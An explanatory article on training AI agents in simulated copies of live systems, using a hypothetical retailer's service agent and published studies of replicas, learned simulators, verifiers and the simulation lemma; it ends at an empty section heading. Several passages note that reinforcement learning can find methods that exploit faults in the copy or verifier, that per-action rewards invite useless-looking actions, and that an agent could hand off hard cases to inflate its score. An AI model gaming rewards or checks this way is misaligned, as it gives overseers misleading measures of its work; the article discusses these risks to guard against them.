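# Keeping an AI system up to standard with training data from a simulated copy of a live system

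## The training loop and its parts

An AI system that works inside a larger system, such as a shop, a radio network or a factory, can get much of its training in a simulated copy of that system. Engineers build the copy, let the AI model attempt tasks in it, and train the model on the attempts. They then deploy the retrained model in the real system, record what happens, and use the records to correct the copy before the next round. Practice in a copy is inexpensive and harms nobody, but the model learns how the copy behaves, which is never exactly how the original behaves.

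The live system is the real system in which the model works, including the people who use it. The copy is the simulated version of that system, and its maintainers are the people who build, correct and update it.

### One turn of the loop

Customers of a hypothetical online retailer write in about late parcels, refunds and double charges, roughly 10,000 cases a month. A service agent built on a language model answers them. The agent can look up orders, change addresses, issue refunds and hand a case to a human colleague. The retailer requires it to resolve at least 95% of cases correctly and retrains it every month in a simulated copy of the shop.

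Each turn of the loop starts in the live shop. Every case leaves records: the customer's messages, the agent's replies, every lookup and refund, and later events such as a second complaint. The maintainers compare these records with the copy and adjust its parameters where the two differ, which is called calibration. If parcels from a new courier take two days longer than the copy assumes, the maintainers change the delivery times until simulated deliveries match the measured ones. They have to build some other changes, such as a new returns policy, into the copy.

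The copy holds a product catalogue, an order database, a payment system that moves no money, and simulated customers. Engineers set tasks in it, each with a starting state and a customer who has a problem. The agent acts and the copy responds until the case closes. A rollout is one complete attempt, with every action and response recorded. A verifier, which may be an ordinary program or another model, then decides whether the rollout succeeded, for example by checking the database for the right refund. These rollouts are the generated data. Training updates the current model using the generated data. Engineers test the updated model, a manager approves the release, and the new agent's cases become next month's records.

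People select the records, update the copy, write the tasks and the verifier's rules, and approve the release. The loop can run unattended between these steps, so a mistake that the maintainers leave in the copy can affect thousands of rollouts before anyone notices.

Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe the same loop in general terms. The AI component queries the copy and receives simulated data. The copy takes real data from the physical system and uses it to update its own model. What the AI has learned is then used to control the physical system. They also distinguish passive observation, which yields a lot of data with little information in each item, from active experiments, which yield less data but answer a particular question. The retailer's monthly records are passive observation, while placing fifty test orders with the new courier would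 be an experiment.

### Why the live system is not enough

Some obstacles to using live data arise in any data collection. Liu and David list cost, privacy and safety. Cost is a particular problem in radio networks because performance depends on local buildings, network layout and traffic. Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks*, consider it impractical to collect enough real data for every setting.

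Learning by trial and error on a live system is also risky because the errors can do real harm. Tao, Xu and You (2025) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization* that free experimentation on an operating network could degrade service, breach contracts with customers and even threaten the network's stability. Similarly, a service agent that experimented on live cases would pay wrong refunds to real people.

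A live system also cannot be reset. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about email, banking and health records, where every attempt writes to a real account and the true state of the system is hidden behind the screen. Training may repeat one task thousands of times and needs the same starting point each time, but the retailer's customer asks for a refund only once. The records show what happened after the agent's reply, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different one.

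Developers who try to train agents on other companies' websites would be blocked because training involves running thousands of agents at once, according to Div Garg, whose start-up AGI builds replicas of popular sites (*Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents*, The Star, 2025, reprinted from The New York Times).

A problem that arises once in 5,000 cases gives the retailer two examples a month, but the maintainers can stage it a thousand times in the copy. They can do this only for problems they know about, so the copy leaves out rare cases that nobody thought to include. Liu and David warn that simulated data tends to be clean and often lacks the noise, variability and rare events of real data.

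### Simulations, shadows and twins

A simulation is a program that imitates how a system behaves over time. It need not be connected to a particular real system; it can imitate a typical warehouse, for example. A digital twin is connected to a particular real system. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as something that mimics a natural, engineered or social system, receives continuing updates from its real counterpart, can predict, and informs decisions. Two-way interaction between the twin and its counterpart is central to this definition. The inclusion of social systems matters for a shop, where much of what happens is customer behaviour.

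Engineers often classify copies by the direction in which data flows automatically. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* (Zech and David, 2026) gives the usual scheme. With a digital model, people transfer the data by hand. With a digital shadow, data flows automatically from the real system to the copy but not back. With a full digital twin, data flows automatically both ways, so the copy can also change the real system. The scheme comes from *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018), a review of manufacturing research that found little published work on full twins and more on models and shadows.

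The retailer has at most a digital shadow by this strict test, because nothing returns to the shop until a manager approves it. The copy still influences the shop every month through the agent that trained in it. Writers on AI training often use "digital twin" more loosely. Ruah and colleagues apply it to high-fidelity simulators of network environments that generate data for a specific deployment, and their definition does not require an automatic return path. In this looser sense, a copy counts as a twin if people regularly update it with data from the live system. This distinction is more useful for training, because the updates determine whether the agent practises in a current copy of the shop or an outdated one.

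### Three kinds of copy

Physical simulators calculate a system's behaviour from the laws of physics. The radio-network simulators that Ruah and colleagues describe contain a three-dimensional model of streets and buildings, and parameters for how each surface reflects, refracts and scatters radio waves. The software traces the paths from transmitter to receiver and predicts the signal that arrives. To calibrate the simulator, the operator sets up a few test transmitters and receivers in the real network and records measurements, *H*. The software then searches for the material parameters, *ρ*, at which the simulated measurements, *Ĥ*(*ρ*), best match *H*. The search is efficient because the software can compute how a small change in each parameter would alter the prediction. But if a wall is in the wrong place in the model, adjusting its material does not correct the error, because a displacement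 of a fraction of a wavelength is enough to change how the reflected signals combine. Repeated measurement is also expensive, so *Automatic Network Planning with Digital Radio Twin* (2025) uses data crowdsourced from mobile users instead of periodic field measurements.

Software replicas are working applications that imitate other applications. AGI's copy of the United Airlines booking site was close enough that United's lawyers sent a takedown notice, after which Garg removed the logo and renamed the site "Fly Unified". The company has also built Omnizon, Staynb and Go Mail, which imitate Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail. *WAREX* (2025) tests web agents on REAL, a collection of replicas with 112 tasks on Omnizon and on imitations of other sites, including Uber and LinkedIn. Pandya and colleagues generate replicas of this kind from written specifications. Replicas are convenient mainly because their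 builders own the database, so they can restore it exactly between attempts and check what an agent actually changed. The retailer has a further advantage because it can run a second instance of its own software, but it can't duplicate its customers, couriers or their vans.

A learned simulator replaces the application with a language model. The model receives the history of an interaction and the agent's latest action, and predicts what the system would send back, such as the output of a command, the next screen of a phone app or a page of search results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained such a simulator on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of software environment. In one experiment, two agents started from the same model. The first practised searching in fictional worlds generated by the simulator, and the second practised with a live search engine.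 On a test of collecting facts from the real web into tables, the first agent scored 50.3% and the second 45.6%, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing entries.

In that result, the copy trained the agent better because it deliberately differed from the original. The simulator was instructed to keep full answers out of its search snippets, so the agent had to open pages and read them, a habit that then helped on the real web. On tool-use tasks, simulated practice without such control instructions brought no meaningful gain, and on one benchmark the success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. With the instructions, which included details of the hidden state behind each task, it rose to 36.1%. The Qwen Team attributes the difference to the uncontrolled simulator having too little grounding to respond faithfully.

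A single copy can combine these approaches. The retailer might run its real order software, a statistical model of delivery times and a language model to simulate the customer, and each would differ from the live system in a different way.

### Two ways to train on generated data

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good work, each pairing a situation with the desired response. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that response more likely. In the retailer's loop, the examples can be rollouts that the verifier passed. Pandya and colleagues stress that clean examples never show how to recover from a mistake.

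In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, often several times. The verifier gives each result a score, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The model can therefore discover methods that no example contained, including methods that succeed only because of a fault in the copy or the verifier.

Offline training and reinforcement learning use the copy differently. Liu and David describe offline training as one large request for data, and reinforcement learning as a stream of small requests with an immediate answer to each. Maintainers can inspect a finished batch of examples and remove the bad ones before offline training starts. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour determines which parts of the copy it visits, and the copy has to respond sensibly in all of them.

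### What a standard is

A standard is a stated minimum level of performance on the live system. It needs a measure, a threshold and a population of cases. "The agent should resolve 95% of cases" gives a threshold but doesn't define "resolve" or specify which cases count. The retailer's full standard might be that at least 95% of the cases that customers open with the agent in a calendar month end with the customer correctly informed and with the order, payment and account in the state that shop policy requires given the true facts. Cases that the agent hands to a colleague still count, because otherwise the agent could raise its score by handing over every difficult case.

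The population of cases used to measure the standard determines which customers it protects. With 10,000 cases a month, the standard allows the agent to get 500 wrong. If 100 of the 10,000 cases concern parcels held at customs, the agent could fail all of them and still meet the standard by resolving about 96% of the rest. A retailer that cares about those customers needs a separate threshold for them.

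The standard applies to the live shop, but the score engineers can most easily get comes from the copy, and the same agent can score differently in each during the same week. Suppose the agent correctly resolves 99% of delivery questions and 91% of refund disputes, both in the copy and in the shop. If the copy contains 70% delivery questions and 30% disputes, the agent scores 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 91 = 96.6%. If the real mix this month is 40% and 60%, its live score is 0.4 × 99 + 0.6 × 91 = 94.2%, so it passes in the copy but falls short in the shop. The difference between performance in the copy and on the live system, here 2.4 percentage points, is the sim-to-real gap. In this example it comes entirely from the mix of cases, but it can also arise because the copy responds differently from the shop or because the verifier accepts work that a customer would not.

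Tao and colleagues found that an agent's score inside a simulated copy can be a poor guide to the quality of that copy. They recorded 36 hours of operation on a small real 5G network, with one base station serving a camera, a laptop and a phone, and used the data to build 100 candidate twins, or simulated copies, of varying quality. They trained an agent in each twin and then ran all 100 agents on the real network. Choosing twins by the reward that agents earned inside them did not reliably screen out the poor ones, and risked discarding the twin that had produced the best agent. A high reward can mean that the agent is good or that the twin is easy, whatever the size of the network. Training in a poor copy can also do harm. Pandya and colleagues found that practice in shallow replicas lowered a model's accuracy on live websites from 80% to 75%.

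### Four routes to degradation

An agent that meets its standard in January can miss it in June because of problems in different parts of the training loop. The most direct cause is an error in the simulated copy. For example, if simulated customers always give the right order number, the agent gets no practice in asking for it.

A copy that was accurate when it was built can also go out of date. Staleness is the error caused by changes in the live system that the copy does not yet contain. Zech and David note that static models of physical systems quickly become obsolete through wear, maintenance and changes in operation. A shop changes faster than most machines, with new products, new policies and different complaints every December.

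Updating the copy from live records can introduce errors, because the agent has helped to produce those records. If it handles refund disputes badly, some customers will stop writing in and telephone their bank instead. The records will then show fewer disputes, and maintainers who trust them will reduce the number of disputes in the copy, so the next agent will get less practice at a task the last one did badly. This effect of a deployed model on the data that people later collect is called performative feedback.

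The generated data is circular in a similar way, because each month's agent trains on rollouts that an earlier agent produced. The earlier agent's habits can pass to the next version, and approaches it rarely tries may disappear from the data. Over several generations, this can cause model collapse, a loss of rare cases, variety and accuracy.

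## How a copy produces training data

Before the first rollout, engineers have to fill the copy of the shop with records so that the agent has something to practise on. They also have to write tasks and check that each one is possible. A mistake in any of these steps, or in the grading afterwards, can cause errors in the generated data.

### Filling the copy and writing tasks

The retailer's copy needs customers, orders, parcels and payments. Real records would be the most realistic, but they contain addresses and payment details that the retailer may not be allowed to use for training. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, recommends artificial records that keep the structure and nuance of a company's real data without exposing it. Public data sometimes helps. Pandya and colleagues filled their imitation of a lodging site with real listings, hosts and reviews from Inside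 Airbnb, a public dataset, but they had to generate the records for their bank, mail and health-care applications.

Artificial records must also be consistent with each other. Every order needs an existing customer, and no refund should predate its payment. In *BehaviorPilot* (2026), a language model builds an environment by first writing a requirements document, then creating the data model, the database and the tools, in that order. The model's instructions require unique identifiers, references that all point to existing records, and no real sensitive data. Automatic checks then test the data and the tools.

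Each task needs a correct outcome for the verifier to check against. Suppose a customer ordered two mugs at $14 each, one arrived broken, and shop policy grants a refund for it. A program can pick the order from the copy's database, and a language model can write the complaint. The correct outcome is a single $14 refund on that order. Pandya and colleagues get their correct outcomes by querying the database when they create each task, so the expected answer always matches the copy's records. It can still be wrong for the real shop if the copy contains an old price or policy.

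Automatic task writing can produce too many tasks of one kind. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks in rounds and aims each round at the learner's failures. In the first round, flight changes made up 93.6% of the verified tasks. The learner also failed every test task that required three or four changes to the stored data. The system then began controlling the number of data changes per task, and 57% of the plans in the second round had three or more. A retailer's task generator could similarly drift towards simple delivery questions unless the maintainers set the mix of tasks.

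Some generated tasks are impossible. For example, a complaint may mention an order that is not in the database, or the copy may have no way to refund one item out of two. The easy way to remove such tasks is to keep only those that an existing model has solved, but this also removes tasks that are merely too hard for that model. Pandya and colleagues instead use a checking agent that operates the application, reads its source code and queries its database, so it can tell impossible tasks from difficult ones.

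### Grading a rollout

The verifier compares the database before and after each rollout. In the broken mug example, it checks for a new $14 refund on the right order. If the agent only tells the customer that the money is on its way, the database has not changed and the rollout fails.

This check suits tasks that change something. For lookup tasks, Pandya and colleagues compare the agent's answer with a value from the database. A task that requires both a change and an answer gets the lower of the two scores. A language model makes the final comparison, because "$288" should match a stored price of $287.62. The model receives the task, the expected result, and either the agent's answer or a list of the database changes. It never receives the rollout or the agent's description of what it did. Comparing two values is much easier than judging whether an agent succeeded from fifty screenshots.

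The comparison's guidelines allow extra changes, so an agent that stars an email while marking it as read still passes. Under the same rule, a service agent could refund the mug, cancel the customer's other order by mistake, and still pass. The retailer would need to add a rule that nothing else in the orders, payments or accounts may change. The retailer's standard also requires the agent to inform the customer correctly. No database table records this, so a person or a language model also has to read the conversation.

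Even a fairly accurate verifier can let many bad examples through. Suppose it passes 90% of correct rollouts and 10% of incorrect ones. If a proportion *p* of the model's rollouts are correct, the share of passed rollouts that are correct is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.4 this is 86%. On hard tasks, where *p* might be 0.1, it is only 50%, because the model produces so few correct rollouts.

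Fine-tuning uses only the rollouts that pass, but reinforcement learning can also use the failures. A common method compares the reward for each attempt at a task with the average reward for a group of attempts. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight attempts at the mug refund succeed, the average is 0.25. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the actions in the failed ones less likely, with a weight of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

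### Echoverse and its stronger teacher

Echoverse, the Microsoft system that Pandya and colleagues described in July 2026, carries out all of these steps. Ten of its twelve replicas imitate whole applications: email, a calendar, team chat, a machine-learning platform, a code-hosting site, a bank, health-care billing, a forum, music streaming and lodging. The other two each provide practice with one awkward control, a date picker or a nested search filter, in a hundred or more designs. Each replica imitates a type of application rather than a particular live system, so none of them is a digital twin.

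Language-model agents build most of each replica. They start from a few handwritten scenarios, expand them into a specification, and turn that into claims that software can check, such as whether a sent message reaches its recipient. Some agents then write the application, others test the claims, and others fix what fails. Task writing begins once at least 95% of the replica's claims pass and no serious fault remains. People supervise the process, and no agent is the only judge of its own work.

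The fine-tuning data came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model far larger than the one being trained. GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and the verifier kept 21,009 successful rollouts, which averaged 19 actions each. The team used them to train Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, to imitate the stronger model, a method known as distillation. A retailer whose agent generates its own rollouts can't expect the same gain, because its data would contain only what the agent can already do at least occasionally.

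The 9B model's average success rate over fourteen sets of test tasks rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for its teacher, GPT-5.4. There was one set for each whole application and two for each control, one of which used designs that were absent from the training data. In the bank application, the 9B model rose from 76.6% to 94.6%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 92.8%. In team chat it rose from 8.6% to 46.7%, still far below GPT-5.4's 76.2%. On date pickers with unfamiliar designs, it reached 52.0%, compared with 94.7% for GPT-5.4.

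All of these scores come from the replicas. The team also tested the model on two benchmarks that use real websites, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. With a browser service that avoids the blocks many sites place on automated visitors, training raised the score from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web. Without the service, the scores rose from 50.9% to 55.6% and from 29.5% to 37.2%. The gains on live sites were therefore 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with an average of about 31 in the replicas.

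Pandya and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, since the benchmarks mostly involve finding information on public sites and the replicas mostly involve changing records behind a login. One result gives this some support. When they added the code-hosting replica to an earlier, smaller training mix, the score on the real GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. But nobody tested the model on a live bank or health-care system, so the sim-to-real gap is unknown for the tasks it trained on most.

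When the team increased the training set from 6,400 to 20,000 rollouts from the same replicas, the average score inside the replicas kept rising, but the WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding more kinds of replica continued to help. For the retailer, this suggests that doubling the monthly number of rollouts could raise the agent's score in the copy without helping customers, and that the money would be better spent on new kinds of case.

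### Shallow and deep builds of the same sites

Pandya and colleagues call a replica deep if it supports every workflow its tasks require, from beginning to end, and if each workflow leaves a result in the database that a verifier can check. In a deep copy of the shop, for example, a refund changes the balance, appears in the customer's account and prevents a second refund. In a shallow copy, the refund button might display a confirmation while the order page still shows the full amount as paid. A replica can lack features that no task uses and still be deep.

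They compared shallow builds, which had short, self-contained tasks, with deep builds, where an early action changed the options available later. They did this on the recipe site Allrecipes and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They trained a separate version of the 9B model for each kind of build, then tested both versions and the original model on the live sites.

| Model | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
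|---|---:|---:|
| Before this training | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| After practice in shallow builds | 75.0% | 48.0% |
| After practice in deep builds | 85.0% | 65.0% |

The proposed explanation is that easy tasks never penalise bad habits such as repeating a click that has no effect. The rollouts fit this explanation, since with deep training 9 of the 37 Hugging Face attempts ran out of steps, down from 15.

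The experiment had only a few dozen tasks per site, so the five-point fall on Allrecipes is about two tasks and could be chance. The improvement on Hugging Face is about six tasks. The two training sets were similar in size but not matched rollout for rollout. Pandya and colleagues treat the result as evidence that shallow practice can be worse than none, and do not use it to estimate how much depth helps.

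### Repairing the replica before training on it

A rollout can fail because the agent made a mistake, but also because the replica is broken, the task is impossible, or the verifier is checking the wrong thing. If engineers blame the agent for all of these failures, training can teach it to avoid features that work on the live system. Echoverse therefore sends failed rollouts back to the checking agents, which sort them by cause. Faults in the replica, the task or the verifier lead to repairs, and only the remaining failures count as evidence of what the model cannot do. When the cause is unclear, the system favours repair, but no repair may reduce what a task requires.

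One fault often blocks many tasks. In the lodging replica, agents could not reliably set the number of guests, so correct bookings never registered. With that control fixed, 78% of the affected bookings could go through, up from 48%. In the forum, agents solved none of one group of 37 tasks before interface repairs and faster page loading, and 36 afterward. The chat application's verifier no longer matched the application's data, and correcting the verifier raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%.

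After two rounds of this process, the model trained on the lodging tasks scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%. Each model was tested in its own version of the replica, on the tasks that version could support. The result therefore shows that the whole process improved, but it can't distinguish a better model from an easier test. A fixed set of tasks on a real lodging site would have distinguished the two.

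Repairing a copy can also make it less like the live system. Human testers can easily miss a fault like the one in the guest control, because they have no difficulty setting the number even when an agent fails. The live system may therefore have the same kind of fault. If the real shop's refund form is as awkward as the copy's, making the copy's form easier will raise the agent's score in the copy but leave it unprepared for the real shop. The maintainers should check the live form before they repair the simulated one.

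### Learning from its own attempts

The fine-tuning data contained only successful attempts. Including the teacher's failures would not have taught the smaller model much about recovery, because a large model tends to make different mistakes from a small one. Pandya and colleagues then trained the 9B model by reinforcement learning in five of the replicas, so that it would train on attempts that included its own mistakes.

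They first let the model try each candidate task four times and kept the 353 tasks it solved one to three times. At each training step, the model attempted 16 tasks eight times each. The database check gave one reward for each whole attempt. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, also looked at screenshots and gave each action a reward of 0 or 1, depending on whether it judged that the action had achieved anything. Without these rewards for individual actions, an attempt of fifty actions would have produced only one reward.

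Rewarding individual actions creates an incentive to take actions that look useful but don't help complete the task. To limit this, the team set the reward for the last action to zero whenever the rollout failed, and added a penalty for stopping with the wrong result. They also left the per-action reward out of the final test. On 125 tasks that the model had not practised, from the same five replicas, the score rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. The live-website tests used the model from before this stage, so they don't show whether the extra practice helped on live websites.

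### Websites cloned from screenshots

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes a system, VeriEnv, that relies more heavily on a language model to build the copy. VeriEnv gives GPT-5.2 screenshots of a real site, and the model writes a working imitation with its own database. The model then uses the imitation in a browser and fixes the faults it finds. Building a site and its tasks took 83 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. VeriEnv failed on 39 of 136 sites, often because the generated application had no working start-up script.

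A language model also writes the tasks and, for each one, a short program that finds the correct answer in the copy's database. For example, one task is to find the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio. The program sorts the listings by price and returns the first, which shows that the task is possible and provides the answer for grading. Each attempt is then graded by fixed rules rather than by a language model.

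Grading by fixed rules can still produce wrong verdicts. Four graduate students examined a small sample and found that 90% of the tasks worked as described, but the grading program gave the right verdict in only 76% of cases. The most common fault occurred when resetting the database filled it with different random data, so the stored answer no longer applied. Chae and colleagues say that running the programs again reliably detects and resolves these errors. The 76% figure doesn't separate failed attempts that were graded as successes from successful attempts that were graded as failures, although the first kind of error does more damage to fine-tuning data.

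Small models attempted the tasks on 97 cloned sites and, unlike in Echoverse's fine-tuning stage, learned from their own attempts, keeping only those that passed. On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of five realistic but self-contained sites, Qwen3-4B rose from 7.9% to 13.9% and LLaMA-3.2-3B from 3.0% to 12.7%. Chae and colleagues also tested the models on live websites with 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, and excluded the test sites from training. Another language model judged these attempts, and Qwen rose from 13.2% to 20.5% and LLaMA from 11.4% to 24.6%.

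The models improved on live sites, but from very low starting points. The gains were also uneven. Qwen improved from 9.4% to 23.5% on tasks of medium difficulty but fell from 11.6% to 7.0% on hard ones. This may be because models that rarely succeed on hard tasks contribute few examples of them, so the filtered data consists mostly of easier tasks.

Another experiment comes closer to the retailer's situation. Chae and colleagues cloned individual WebArena sites and trained agents in the clones over repeated rounds, treating the original sites as stand-ins for live services. The agents kept improving from round to round, and improved more than agents that trained with a language model as judge. The largest gains were on a shopping site and a content-management site. But the originals were fixed test sites, so the experiment could not show what happens when a live shop changes between rounds.

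### A language model in place of the application

Building an application takes work even when language models write the code. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) avoided that work in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* by having an off-the-shelf language model simulate the application. If the agent asks for a customer's details, the model writes a plausible customer record.

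Simia-SFT, a fine-tuning method, starts with existing rollouts. OpenAI's GPT-5 or o4-mini receives one of them, along with the available tools and policy rules, and writes a new rollout in a single pass. It invents the user's request, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the application's responses. A program then repairs formatting errors and rejects calls to tools that don't exist. Nothing checks whether an action in the new rollout, such as a refund, would have been correct, so the quality of the examples depends on the model that wrote them.

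The method worked well on τ²-Bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. Li and colleagues generated 90,000 rollouts from about 5,000 starting ones. Training on the generated rollouts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 36.9% to 58.9%, above GPT-4o's 54.2%. Training on only 5,000 generated rollouts still gave better results on this benchmark than training on the 5,000 originals, which came from a working environment. On two other benchmarks, equal amounts of simulated and real-environment data gave similar results.

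The retail results also fall short of a standard like 95%. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 61.7% of retail tasks on a single attempt, and 38.6% when all three attempts had to succeed. A customer with a refund problem gets one attempt, but the retailer handles similar problems thousands of times and needs the agent to be consistent.

In Li and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method, Simia-RL, the agent chooses its own actions while o4-mini simulates the application and, at the end, scores the attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. They compared this with training on the actual software of OfficeBench, a benchmark that tests office work across programs such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. The agents practised on tasks that use one program and were tested on tasks that require two or three.

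| Training of the 7B model | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Followed by practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Followed by practice in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues explain the surprising result with an example. When an agent tries to schedule a meeting at an unsuitable time, the real software returns a brief, fixed error message. The simulator instead returns a message explaining that the meeting overlaps with a lunch break, so the agent can correct itself. More attempts therefore end in a reward, which gives the agent more successes to learn from.

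That explanation is plausible but rests on one case study. The simulator also determined the reward, so the messages may not have been the only cause. The difference may also be small in absolute terms. The two-program scores are consistent with a test of about 50 tasks, which would mean that the results for the simulated and real environments differ by two tasks. The experiment does support the idea that an inexact copy can train an agent better than the original, as happened with the Qwen Team's search simulator. The retailer could therefore have its copy explain rejected refunds during training, provided that the agent later practises with the shop's real, terse messages.

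*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) presents DreamGym, in which a language model generates tasks and reasons step by step about what each action would change. It adjusts the tasks as the agent improves, so they remain difficult but possible. In experiments, agents improved with synthetic practice alone and also when they moved from synthetic practice to the original environment. According to VentureBeat's *Meta's DreamGym framework trains AI agents in a simulated world*, DreamGym matched popular reinforcement-learning methods without any real interactions in settings where real practice is possible but expensive. As with OfficeBench, success in an original test environment is weaker evidence than success in a working business.

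A language model that simulates an application has to stay consistent with the data it has already generated. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) gives its simulator six rules, which include keeping earlier facts unchanged and returning data in the exact format of the real interface. A program checks the format, and the same language model checks whether the response is consistent with the history. To save time, that history contains only earlier calls to the same application, so a refund recorded in the payment system would be missing from it when the model simulated the customer's inbox.

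Ordinary software can limit the damage a language model does to a simulated copy. *SynthCorp* (2026), a platform for building tests of data-analysis agents, lets a language model change the simulated company only through twelve fixed operations. Its developers made the operations simple enough that the model can use them without inventing fields or corrupting the records. A retailer could likewise have a language model write the simulated customers' messages while the retailer's own order software determines whether a refund goes through.

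### Who acts, who simulates and who grades

The pipelines differ most in how many roles they give to the same model.

| Pipeline | Who attempts the task | What responds | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoverse, fine-tuning | GPT-5.4 | Application with a database | Database reference, compared by a language model |
| Echoverse, reinforcement learning | The 9B model in training | The same applications | The same check, plus GPT-4.1's reward for each action |
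| VeriEnv | The small model in training | Website written by GPT-5.2 | Program written by a language model |
| Simia-SFT | GPT-5 or o4-mini | The same model, in the same pass | Format checks only |
| Simia-RL | The model in training | o4-mini | o4-mini |

Separate roles make it more likely that one part of the process will expose a mistake in another. In VeriEnv, the grading program reads its answer from the cloned site. If GPT-5.2 got the original site's price calculation wrong, the clone and the program will produce the same wrong figure. But the code stays the same after that, and a person can inspect it. In Simia-RL, o4-mini generates new responses in every rollout and then judges the outcome, so the same error can affect both without leaving faulty code that a person could find.

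Simia-SFT simulates the most, because one model writes the parts of the user, the agent and the application. But the data trains a different model, and the starting examples come from another source. The most closed loop would have the retailer's own agent play the customer and the shop, grade the result and then train on it. Suppose that agent has wrongly learned that customers have 60 days to return a product, when the limit is 30. If it grants a refund on day 45, the simulated shop pays it and the grader approves, because the same model with the same error plays both roles. If the shop's own order software replaced the simulated shop, it would reject the refund the first time the agent tried.

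## How errors in the copy become errors in the model

Suppose the retailer's copy gives a wrong response to 1% of the agent's actions. It might show an outdated delivery date or reject a refund that the real shop would accept. If each rollout has 30 actions and the errors are independent, about 26% of rollouts will contain at least one wrong response (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). To bring that share below 5%, the maintainers would have to cut the error rate to about 0.17% per action.

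Some wrong responses are harmless, such as a delivery date that is one day out when the customer wants an invoice. Others lead to further errors, because the copy bases later responses on its own earlier ones. If it fails to record the refund for the broken mug, the order page still shows the full price, the simulated customer complains again, and the agent practises an argument that would never have arisen in the real shop. Errors can also cluster. If they all concerned parcels held at customs, the average error rate could still be 1% per action. Far fewer than 26% of rollouts would then go wrong, but they would include nearly every customs case.

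### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a result from reinforcement learning theory, limits how far errors in the copy can shift an agent's score. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to work that Kearns and Singh published in 2002.

The lemma concerns one agent, with its behaviour fixed, running in both the live system and the copy. At each step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less: a reward *t* steps ahead has weight *gᵗ*, where *g* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent's value is the expected total of these weighted rewards, written *V* for the live system and *V̂* for the copy, and it cannot exceed 1/(1 − *g*).

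The error *e* describes how badly the copy predicts the next step. It is the largest total variation distance, over all situations and actions, between the copy's probabilities and the live system's. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one event. If the shop accepts a certain refund 90% of the time and the copy accepts it 91% of the time, the distance is 0.01. Provided that the copy assigns rewards correctly, the lemma states:

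|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ *ge* / (1 − *g*)²

The square appears because the horizon contributes two factors. An agent with discount factor *g* has an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − *g*) steps. A wrong response can occur at any of these steps, and each one can lose all the reward that follows, which is also at most 1/(1 − *g*).

With *g* = 0.97, the agent looks about 33 steps ahead. If *e* = 0.01, the bound is 0.97 × 0.01 / 0.03², or about 10.8, where the maximum value is 33.3. An estimate of the agent's value made in the copy could therefore be wrong by almost a third of the maximum. With *g* = 0.99 and the same *e*, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so it rules out almost no error.

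Lobel and Parr explain why the bound is so loose for long tasks. The usual proof adds a fresh error *e* at every step, so after enough steps it counts more than 100% of the probability as wrong. They instead track the overlap between what happens in the copy and in the live system. At least 1 − *e* of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − *e*)*ᵗ* remains after *t* steps, which is the same calculation that gave 74% for 30 actions. Their bound is 1/(1 − *g*) − 1/(1 − *g*(1 − *e*)), which gives 8.1 instead of 10.8 in the first example and 50 instead of 99 in the second.

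No better bound is possible from the same information, because there is a pair of systems that reaches it. In this pair, the live system gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the copy has a small chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward from then on. Mistakes in a shop are easier to recover from, since a customer who gets the wrong delivery date can ask again. The lemma also uses the copy's largest error in any situation. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the situations the agent visits in the copy, so a fault in a workflow that the agent never uses doesn't count.

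Experiments also suggest that the worst case is unusual. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) derived a related bound that was best when the agent didn't use a learned simulator, but their agents learned much faster with one.

The overlap argument applies directly to the retailer's agent, which either resolves a case or doesn't. With *e* = 0.01 and 30 actions, its success rates in the copy and the shop can differ by up to 26 percentage points, so an agent that scores 96% in the copy could resolve as few as 70% of live cases. With a copy of this quality, the lemma isn't enough to show that the agent meets a 95% standard, but it does show that shorter tasks help, as does making the copy more accurate in the situations the agent actually reaches.

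### Training favours what the copy overrates

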